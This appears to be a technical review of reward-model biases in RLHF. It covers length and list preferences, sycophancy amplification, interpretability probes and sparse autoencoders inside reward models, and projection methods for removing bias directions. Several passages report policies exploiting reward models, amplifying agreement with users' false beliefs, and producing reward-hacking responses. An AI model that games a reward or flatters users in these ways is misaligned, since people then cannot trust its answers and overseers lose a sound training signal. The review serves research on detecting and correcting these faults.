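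A feature can also be more or less available. A successful scratch by the robot requires contact with the itch, some movement since the last contact, and limited force. The reward model received all the information needed to work this out, but it failed even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Adding an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully improved performance sharply. This fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features that are easy to extract.

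Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training situations, but it learned to exploit the penalty and did even worse. Their success rates are probably a poor guide to language models, because the reward networks were small, a program supplied the labels, and every trajectory was one expert's behaviour with varying amounts of disturbance. But chatbot training also combines correlated features with strong optimisation.

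### Length

Early evidence from language models concerned the length of answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from Llama-7B on three datasets: WebGPT (people's choices between answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (dialogues with automatically generated preferences). They then used each reward model to train a chatbot, also from Llama-7B, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The chatbots' answers became longer on all three datasets, with the average on WebGPT rising from 100 tokens to 230.

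To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and measured the increase within each group.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation of learned reward with length | Share of reward increase not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27.2% |

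The reward models learned a strong preference for longer answers from data that favored them only weakly. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward model predicted each training comparison and found that most predictions stayed close to fifty-fifty. People had preferred the longer answer in most of the comparisons it got confidently right, and the shorter answer in most of those it got confidently wrong. The model seems to have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy examples, and to have learned little from the rest.

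To check whether better features were available, the researchers removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the correlation with length fell to −0.09 and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so the model could learn something other than length. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This model may not have been able to extract a better feature from these data, so it is hard to say that it had ignored one.

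Newer reward models show weaker correlations with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.27 on RewardBench 2, a common benchmark of human preferences, for two 8-billion-parameter models built on Llama, one from the Allen Institute for AI and one from Skywork. But benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that separate preferred from rejected answers. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten most informative features concerned things like length and formatting, and most of these were associated with rejected answers. A reward model might therefore do well or badly on that part for reasons unrelated to quality.

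### Separating features that occur together

A correlation between reward and length might really be due to something else that long answers have in common. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, tried to separate such effects with a regression. They had GPT-4 Turbo label each text in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the features that training was supposed to reward. The other 17, which they call spoiler features, included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

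$$r(t) = a + \sum_k b_k f_k(t) + \text{error},$$

where $f_k(t)$ is 1 if text $t$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is a separate constant for each prompt. The coefficient $b_k$ estimates how much feature $k$ adds to the score when the other labelled features stay the same.

Two versions of OpenAssistant's reward model, both built on the language model DeBERTa-v3-large, differed in whether their training data included Anthropic's. The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 without Anthropic's data and 2.09 with it, while the coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. So preference training can shift a reward model towards the intended features, though here it left a substantial reward for eloquence.

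The second version still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs. Some of these pairs may be mislabeled. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs that both versions got wrong, compared with 86% of the pairs that both got right. But GPT-4 Turbo might share some of the reward model's biases, and Revel and colleagues found that some labels changed when they used a different language model.

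They also had another language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite 1% of the pairs, and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features they checked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds of a new error rose by 13%. The effect was small, but the reward model was responding to tone even though the helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed.

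Rewriting a text to change one feature can itself mislead, because the language model often changes other features too. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a text that begins with a vowel and contains typing errors scores −7.6. A rewrite that begins with a consonant scores −5.6, which suggests that the reward model penalizes initial vowels, but the rewrite also corrected the errors. When the text is rewritten again to begin with a vowel, it still scores −5.6, so the initial letter had no effect. *RATE* therefore compares the two rewrites with each other, since both have the same incidental corrections.

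*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used this method to change the length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness of an answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested four reward models trained on Skywork's comparisons, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as graders. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority judgment counted.

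On average, the presence of a feature correlated at 0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's, so the reward models clearly favoured these features while people slightly disliked them. The features differed a lot, however. The reward models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people usually did too, and the two disagreed only about 15% of the time. People favoured sycophantic answers roughly 50% of the time and the reward models did so about as often, but the three graders favoured them 75–85% of the time.

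The training data explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises a theoretical analysis by Moya and colleagues, which found that models rely on a spurious feature either because preferred answers contain more of it on average or because it correlates with the qualities people care about. The list and jargon figures are examples of the first cause. But a 54.4% tendency seems too weak to account for how strongly the reward models favoured jargon, so they must have amplified the tendency or got some of it from their base models.

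### Agreement with the user

Optimisation can amplify a bias further. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives when this happens. Suppose a user states a false belief, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and a share $p$ of the base model's answers agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the correcting ones, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. After ideal training, the share of agreeing answers is

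$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

so sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. For example, if 30% of answers agree, each of them scores 0.5 more than every correction, and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$. The share rises from 30% to 54%. If the base model never agrees with the false belief, the reward has nothing to amplify.

Doubling every score in this example would raise the share to 76% without changing the reward model's accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

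Weak optimisation increases sycophancy when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia show that if people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, this depends on the average log-odds with which people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, not on how often they prefer it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. People then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$. Very weak optimisation would therefore reduce sycophancy slightly. Stronger optimisation discards the absurd answer and favours the other nine. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is already about 1.35 and $m_0$ is 1, so sycophancy rises.

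Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with three open reward models (one based on DeBERTa-v3, one on OpenLLaMA-3B, and Beaver-7B). Agreeing answers had the higher average reward for about 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a Llama 3 chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and less sycophantic on the others.

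The reward models therefore scored correction higher on most prompts, which is better than the paper's title might suggest. The 30–40% figure may also be too high, because the researchers got the two kinds of answers by giving the chatbot different instructions. The agreeing answers may have been more encouraging in tone, and a reward model could have scored them higher more for their tone than for their agreement.

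### When is a feature spurious?

Longer answers can contain more information, and lists can be easier to follow. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate. A reward model that favours long answers hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Lamparth and colleagues offer a definition. Take a list of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ and a fixed collection of prompts and responses. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, once we know the prompt and all the other features, it provides no further information about the average true reward. In symbols,

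$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\mid x,\ \phi_j(x,y)\ \text{for all}\ j\neq i\big]$$

does not depend on $\phi_i(x,y)$.

Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious can depend on the other features in the list, even when the answers and the people judging them stay the same. Suppose an answer's value is the number of relevant facts it contains, and its length is that number plus some padding. If the list includes the number of facts, length is spurious, because two answers with the same facts are equally good whatever their length. If the list leaves out the number of facts, length is relevant, because longer answers are better on average.

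It also requires the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause people's preferences. Some methods rely on an assumption about which features these are. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the content of a response into factors that determine the true reward and factors that don't, such as length, and requires the reward to ignore the second kind. This is right if the division is right, but in the case without a feature for facts, it would discard useful information.

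Asking people about pairs of answers that differ in one feature is more convincing, because it tests the reward model and people on the same change. By this test, a preference for lists is mostly not a bias. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models against lists, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The test's results depend on how the researchers make the change. They lengthened answers with redundant phrases, so they measured what people think of padding. People might have judged longer answers differently if the added text had contained more facts.

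Sycophancy is harder to classify. Shapira and colleagues regard it as a property of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. If labellers prefer to hear that the user is right, a reward model that learns this preference predicts their choices correctly. It is wrong only by another standard, such as whether the user ends up with a true belief, and the model can't learn from the same labellers' comparisons which standard to use.

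How much length to reward may be the more practical question. The feeding robot's reward used a relevant feature and was right about it over most of the data, but it kept rising past the point where it should have started to fall. Rewarding length may go wrong in the same way if extra words improve a short answer and spoil a long one. One of Singhal and colleagues' experiments suggests this. They replaced the learned WebGPT reward with one that rose with length up to 156 tokens and then fell. The resulting chatbot averaged 118 tokens per answer, and language-model judges preferred it to the original chatbot 56% of the time. The chatbot trained on the learned reward averaged 230 tokens and won 58% of the time.

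## What do probes find inside reward models?

Rewriting an answer, or scoring every possible one-word answer, reveals what a reward model prefers but not how it arrives at the score. To find that out, researchers examine the numbers inside the network. This is easier with a reward model than with a model that generates text, which ends with a separate probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens. A reward model with a linear head ends with a single number,

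$$r = w\cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the last hidden state, $w$ the weights of the head and $b$ a constant. Only the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ affects the score, so researchers can measure how much each part of the network adds in that one direction.

### Reading a score along the reward head

These networks build the hidden state by addition, starting with a vector for the last token. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Suppose a tiny reward model has one layer and a hidden state of three numbers, with $w = (2, -1, 0)$ and $b = 0$.

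| Component | Adds to the hidden state | Adds to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0.1, 0.2, 0) | 0.0 |
| Attention | (0.4, 0.3, 2) | 0.5 |
| MLP | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1.0 |
| Total | (1.0, 0.5, 3) | 1.5 |

The last column is exact, because the dot product of $w$ with a sum equals the sum of the dot products. (Real networks also rescale the vector just before the head, and the calculation has to include that step.)

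Now suppose the third number records accuracy, with 3 for an accurate answer and −3 for an inaccurate one. An inaccurate answer with the hidden state $(1.0, 0.5, -3)$ also scores 1.5. A linear probe would detect accuracy perfectly from the third number, but the head's weight on that number is zero, so accuracy doesn't affect the score. Judging by its scores alone, this model looks just like one whose features leave out accuracy. It is much easier to fix, though, because changing the weight on the third number would be enough.

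### Where the score takes shape

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that applies this idea to real reward models. Nadaf tested it on two open models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, each with 32 layers and about 8 billion parameters, using about 695 pairs of responses from the benchmark RewardBench. ArmoRM predicts 19 qualities and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single $w$. The library instead uses the average of ArmoRM's 19 directions, which makes the ArmoRM results harder to interpret.

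The library's first tool projects the hidden state after each layer onto $w$ and compares the preferred response with the rejected one. In Skywork, the difference reached half its final value about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, it did so 64–78% of the way through on average, with much more variation between pairs. Skywork's earlier layers may still contain information about which response is better, but along other directions, which the last layers then turn towards $w$.

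Component attribution, the second tool, calculates the last column of the table above for all 64 attention blocks and MLPs. In both models, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs. Skywork's ten largest contributors were also nearly the same for every kind of comparison. Attribution therefore shows which components contribute most to Skywork's score, but it does little to distinguish between values.

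It also measures only direct contributions. In the example, the starting vector adds nothing to the score, but the attention block and the MLP compute their outputs from it, so changing it could change what they add. Activation patching tests for such indirect effects. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the researcher copies an internal state from one run of the network into another and measures how the behaviour changes. Here, the network runs on the preferred response, with one component's output replaced by its output from a run on the rejected response.

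Nadaf found that attribution did not predict the effects of patching. The rank correlation between the two across the 64 components averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On a Skywork helpfulness pair, the final MLP had the largest attribution (5.60) but almost no effect when patched, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31. He suggests that other paths through the network can compensate for a late component but not for an early one.

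Compensation can't explain the result for the final MLP, because only the rescaling step and the head come after it. The final MLP may simply add about the same amount to both responses, so that swapping its output changes little. The figure for the first MLP is also suspiciously large. Skywork's scores for preferred and rejected responses on the helpfulness pairs differed by only 6.4 on average, so replacing one early component had almost five times the effect expected from replacing the whole response. Mixing the two runs probably put the network into a state unlike any it normally computes. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists this as one of the main risks of patching. Patching is also most informative when the two inputs differ in a controlled way, but ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once.

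The patching experiment used one pair for each of three kinds of comparison in each model, so the correlations describe six examples. The library's built-in bias tests use one to three pairs each. For sycophancy, two pairs gave effect sizes of −5.82 in Skywork and −11.92 in ArmoRM. These values are so large mostly because the two pairs happened to vary little, and a test with a single pair gave an infinite effect. Nadaf treats these numbers as rough indications and recommends larger custom sets.

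He also extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting responses, added them to Skywork's hidden states in varying amounts and measured the change in reward. The reward rose linearly for all six concepts, with slopes from 0.71 to 1.00. The cosine between a concept's direction and $w$ ranged from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement, much larger than the cosine of about 0.016 that two random directions typically have in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

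Each of these slopes is between 2.8 and 3 times the corresponding cosine. Adding $\alpha v$ to the last hidden state changes the score by $\alpha\,w\cdot v$, which is linear in $\alpha$, with a slope proportional to the cosine if the vectors have equal lengths. The intervention therefore added little to the cosines as evidence that the model uses the concepts. Confidence and hedging both raised the reward, even though they are close to opposites, so the directions may share a component unrelated to either concept.

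### Splitting the hidden state into named features

A concept direction requires someone to think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ from the hidden states themselves, and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\,d_i + c,$$

where $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active and $c$ is a constant vector. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, usually with the help of a language model. With a linear head, the score splits in the same way. Feature $i$ adds $f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$, and $w\cdot d_i$ is the same for every response.

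In the three-number example, a dictionary might contain $(1, 0.5, 0)$ for politeness and $(0, 0, 1)$ for accuracy. The accurate answer is then 1 times the politeness vector plus 3 times the accuracy vector. Politeness contributes $1 \times 1.5 = 1.5$ to the score and accuracy contributes $3 \times 0 = 0$.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a scorecard of this kind. Its training penalises errors along $w$ separately, because an error that is small overall can still matter to the score. In the example, an error of 0.2 in the first number changes the score by 0.4, while the same error in the third number does not change it. However, the scorecard describes a reward network reconstructed from a chatbot's behaviour, and the reward model that trained the chatbot may work differently. Nadaf lists the same analysis of an existing reward model as a future experiment.

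The scorecard also requires the dictionary to describe the last hidden state. Three other studies placed their autoencoders earlier in the network, where the weights of an ordinary reward head don't apply, so connecting features with preferences required another method.

### Safety features and the data that teach them

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 comparisons concerning safety. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on hidden states three quarters of the way through the network. To find relevant features, they compared each feature's total activation on chosen responses, $h_i^+$, with its total on rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

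$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-ranking features for relevance to safety, and 32 with the top rating remained.

The top-ranked feature, number 1472, scored 0.59, meaning it was more active on chosen responses. Yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. The feature may respond to harm as a topic, which a careful refusal also mentions. If so, GPT-4o's description is right about the topic but wrong about the attitude toward it.

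To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to rank the training comparisons by how strongly each favoured safe behaviour, then reversed the labels of the highest-ranking ones and trained new reward models. Reversing the top 0.5%, about 510 comparisons, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1%, while reversing the same number at random did not lower it. Reversing the top 5% lowered safety accuracy to 71.8% but left accuracy on ordinary chat at about 91%. Reversing the 5% of comparisons with the largest reward differences instead lowered safety accuracy to 77.7% and chat accuracy to 57.5%. Removing the lowest-ranking 4% of comparisons raised safety accuracy slightly, to 94.2%.

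This confirms that the features identify comparisons that teach safety, but not that the original reward model uses the features when it scores a response, because nobody changed them inside that model. The study also didn't compare the features with a search for words about crime and violence, which might have found many of the same comparisons.

### Reward models made from features

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes the features part of the reward model. The method, SARM, trains an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle of a Llama 3 model, discards the later layers, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of the feature activations. Training on about 80,000 comparisons then adjusts the weights and the layers below the autoencoder, but not the autoencoder. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter model has 65,536 features,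 of which at most 192 are active for any response.

Every feature now has a readable weight. A feature named for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for ethical considerations has +0.00071. The feature for derogatory and offensive content has −0.00083, and the one for harmful advice has −0.00088. Some of the example texts fit these names poorly. The ethics feature was active on a stock closing line that invites further questions, and the offensive content feature was active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. The positive weight on calculations also doesn't mean that the model rewards correct ones. Two solutions to the same problem may activate the feature equally, and then it doesn't affect which one scores higher.

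Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else, including the rejected responses to those prompts. Since the reward is a weighted sum, changing a weight necessarily affects every response on which the feature is active. The experiment showed that these were mostly the right responses. This is the most direct confirmation in the three studies, though it covers only one feature.

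Making the reward model interpretable did not reduce its accuracy at the largest size. The interpretable version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the ordinary Skywork model and 68.4 when a random layer replaced the trained autoencoder. The versions built from a 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 and 64.2. However, training changed the layers that feed the features, so it may have changed what some features respond to. Features therefore need to be named using the finished model, as they were in this study.

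SparseRM, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), leaves the language model unchanged. It uses published autoencoders for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B and layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. It selects 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses than on rejected ones, and 128 with the opposite pattern. It then projects the hidden state onto the directions of these 256 features, and a small network turns these projections into a score. The table gives the accuracy with Gemma 2 9B on tests of safety, resistance to adversarial prompts, and truthfulness.

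| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Using the selected directions instead of the whole state barely reduced accuracy. But random directions came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on finding meaningful features. A few hundred random projections preserve a lot of information about a hidden state. Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter training data for a chatbot, and filtering with the selected directions gave slightly better results than filtering with the whole state. They did not change individual features to check whether the score changed as expected from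 their interpretation.

*SteerRM* (2026), which uses features of this kind to edit existing reward models, points out that SARM and SparseRM both build new ones. These two methods show that a reward can be computed from readable features, but not that ordinary reward models already compute it that way. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that an autoencoder learns its features separately from the reward, so those features may be irrelevant to preferences.

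Their alternative trains several linear heads together on a frozen reward model. A router chooses among the heads according to the prompt, and penalties make the heads differ. On data from four known subject areas, 84.8% of the prompts most strongly assigned to a head belonged to that head's main area, compared with 60.8% without the penalties. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. These heads are easier to label, but labels such as "cooking" and "fiction" only describe the subjects on which a head is active. Someone still has to find out what the head rewards within its subject.

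### Probing for six qualities at once

Researchers who already know which qualities they care about can look for them directly. Huo and colleagues froze a range of open reward models, from 2 to 13 billion parameters, and trained linear classifiers on the last hidden state to detect harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained each classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and tested it on about 1,000. The easier version of the test used two labels for each quality.

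The classifiers averaged 75.2% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and 79.6% on the best reward model built from that family. Preference training therefore seems to add only a little to what a chat model already represents. No reward model came first on all six qualities.

Some classifiers may have learned only to give every response the most common label, which would make identical scores across models likely. UltraRM-13B and RM-Gemma-2B, a much smaller reward model from another family, both scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness, and five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. Most of RM-Gemma-2B's other scores recur in the same way, and they average 74.4%. If constant guessing scores about that much, 75.2% is less impressive than it looks. The classifier's higher harmlessness score with Llama 2 13B Chat, 78.1%, would then not show that preference training removed a feature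 from UltraRM-13B, a model of the same size, because the 54.5% would show only that the classifier failed to learn.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models, using two base models and five amounts of preference data, and then used each reward model to train a chatbot. For every quality, the classifiers' accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often a language model, judging in place of people, preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the untrained version's. This makes probing a useful way to compare reward models that takes little compute. The correlation is weaker evidence that the rewards depend on the probed features, because more data and a larger base model could separately improve both the classifiers' accuracy and the chatbot's answers.

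Their second method is meant to identify which quality a particular score relies on. They group labelled examples by quality, compute the average hidden state of each group, and measure how far a new response is from these averages. They take a short distance as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. But the distance doesn't involve $w$. In the three-number example, accurate and inaccurate answers form two well-separated groups, and a new answer can be very close to one of them even though accuracy has no effect on its score.

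The researchers also used the distances to decide which responses to leave out of the chatbot's training, dropping those that were far from every group. The chatbot's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas leaving out the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%. This suggests that the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike the labelled examples, whichever features it uses.

### Features that are present but unused

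Responses that exploit a reward model give more direct evidence that it contains information its score doesn't use. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that genuine and exploitative responses with equally high scores could often be told apart from the reward model's hidden states. This may partly reflect who wrote the responses, since the genuine ones came from a preference dataset and the exploitative ones from a model trained to find weaknesses. Even so, the hidden states contained a relevant difference that the score did not reflect.

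The same gap appears in models that control software agents. *Claim Laundering* (2026) compared the model's own output score with a linear probe on its hidden state as ways to tell whether an agent's last action had worked. In a simulated household, the probes separated successes from failures perfectly, while the output scores ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 72–96% of the time. On phone tasks, a probe trained on only ten labelled episodes did better than the model's score.

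Models can retain information even when their behaviour breaks down. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes models that had to keep track of a hidden state to earn rewards. In two training runs, performance fell below that of random play, but probes still identified the state with accuracies of 0.78 and 0.90. A probe on the base model had already reached 0.87 before any of this training, compared with 0.14 for guessing. The probes' success was therefore almost no evidence of whether the models had learned to act on what they represented.

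Checking whether a probe's direction is perpendicular to $w$ can mislead us about whether a reward model uses a feature when features occur together. Suppose accurate answers differ from inaccurate ones by $(0.5, 0, 6)$ on average in the three-number model. A probe that reads only the third number is perpendicular to $w$, yet accurate answers score 1 point higher on average because of the difference in the first number. If the first number measures politeness, the reward follows accuracy only as long as accurate answers are also the polite ones. Separating the effects of accuracy and politeness requires changing one while holding the other fixed, either in the text or inside the network.

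### Failed probes and unstable dictionaries

A linear probe can also miss a feature that the network does represent. In the earlier example of blunt and tactful remarks, a hidden state might contain one number for bluntness and another for what the listener asked for. A small nonlinear network could detect whether the two match, but no linear probe could. Later layers can still compute the match from an early hidden state, but a linear head applied to the last hidden state can't, because it has the same limitation as the probe.

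Sparse autoencoders have a different weakness: training one again produces a different dictionary of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point, and found that they shared only 30% of their features. The type that keeps a fixed number of the most active features, which both SAFER and SARM use, was less stable than an older type.

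This affects how one reads a scorecard. In the three-number example, the first two numbers of the hidden state are $(1, 0.5)$ and contribute 1.5 to the score. A dictionary with the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ splits this into a bonus of 2 and a penalty of 0.5. A dictionary with $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ splits it into bonuses of 1 and 0.5, with no penalty. Both reproduce the hidden state and the score exactly, but an auditor would describe the model differently depending on which dictionary they used.

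The problem may be less serious for the features that matter most. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to reconstruct hidden states and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Groups of unstable features tend to span the same few dimensions in every run, as the two dictionaries in the example do. A sensible precaution would be to train several autoencoders and rely on the total contribution of such a group, or on features that keep reappearing. The SAFER and SARM studies named individual features from a single dictionary.

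Even a stable feature can be mislabeled. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) trained an autoencoder on reasoning classed as good or bad by its reward. The autoencoder's features separated the two, but further tests showed that they mostly detected whether the response contained a complete answer. A simple classifier based on word frequencies also separated the two fairly well. Comparison with simple text features is therefore a basic check on any claim that a reward model represents reasoning or safety.

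### How far the evidence reaches

The reward models in these studies have between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and researchers can download their weights. Larger open models exist, including one with 70 billion parameters that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested without examining its internals. The Skywork model that Nadaf examined was trained on about 80,000 comparisons. Its developers have since released a successor, described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), along with a collection of 40 million comparisons. Nadaf expects attribution and patching to disagree even more in larger models, but he has not tested this.

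All of these methods need access to the weights, so outsiders can't use them on the reward models that leading laboratories use in training. Outsiders also don't know how many of those models still have a linear head. A generative reward model has no single vector $w$ to project onto. Researchers can still probe its hidden states for concepts, but to connect a concept to the verdict, they would have to trace its effects through every word of the written assessment.

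## Can unwanted features be removed from a reward model?

If a probe finds a direction in a reward model that tracks length or flattery, researchers can try to reduce that bias by deleting the direction. This takes a few hundred example pairs instead of a new preference dataset, and often no retraining. Several methods of this kind published in 2026 weaken the biases they target. It is less clear that they lead to better chatbots, because the deleted feature usually carried some useful information and a chatbot trained on the repaired reward may exploit another flaw.

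### Projecting a direction out of the hidden state

*One Bias After Another* starts from pairs of responses that differ in the unwanted feature. The researchers average the last hidden states of the responses that have it, subtract the average for those that don't, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, the difference-of-means probe. They then remove the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along $p$:

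$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the operation is a null-space projection, which leaves nothing along $p$. The reward head $w$ stays the same, so the score changes by $-\alpha\,(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$. Responses with a lot of the feature lose reward if its weight in the head, $w\cdot p$, is positive and gain reward if it is negative.

The researchers built the length probe from correct solutions to school maths problems, which averaged 171 words, and padded versions of the same solutions, which averaged 477. They then checked how often each reward model preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one of about 184 words.

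| Reward model | Concise solution, before → after | Padded solution, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The newer models gave padded solutions lower scores, probably because their developers had trained them not to favour length, and the projection removed some of this penalty. The older DeBERTa model had the usual bias towards length. The projection removed that bias but gave the model no better basis for choosing, so its choices were then no better than guesses.

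Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The projection also brought this hedging penalty to within four points of zero in all five models, but it removed some justified preferences. On maths questions that the Skywork Llama model ranked correctly, the model always scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one before the projection, but only 60% of the time afterwards.

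A related experiment attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each correct answer. It measured the correlation between the rating a reward model preferred and whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. Full projection raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen 8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama, whose preference for confident answers had evidently contained some information about which answers were right. Half-strength projection left Skywork Llama's correlation at 0.35.

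Position bias, a preference for answers in a particular place in a list, fell significantly in only some of the models. Two other biases were hard to remove, including a tendency to reward text that resembles the output of particular language models. The researchers could not trace this tendency to a single direction.

The other was sycophancy. On maths questions that the AllenAI model could answer correctly by itself, it favoured a user's wrong suggestion 75.6% of the time before the projection and 88.7% after. On questions it would have got wrong, it favoured a user's correct suggestion 96.3% of the time before and 27.6% after. Other models became less sycophantic on some datasets, but they usually favoured correct suggestions much less often too.

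The researchers report that the reward models largely kept their general accuracy, with the average on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length, position and uncertainty projections were applied together. Their statistical test allowed a drop of up to five points, which is generous. They also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 maths solutions. The length projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, and no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

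### Switching off features in earlier layers

*SteerRM* edits the reward model near the start of the network because formatting shows up most clearly there. The researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type, and then strip the markup from a copy of each. They ran both versions through the reward model and used published sparse autoencoders to split its hidden states into features. A feature scored highly if it was consistently much more active on the Markdown version. They set the ten highest-scoring features in the first ten layers to zero, rebuilt the hidden states from the remaining features, and let the network continue.

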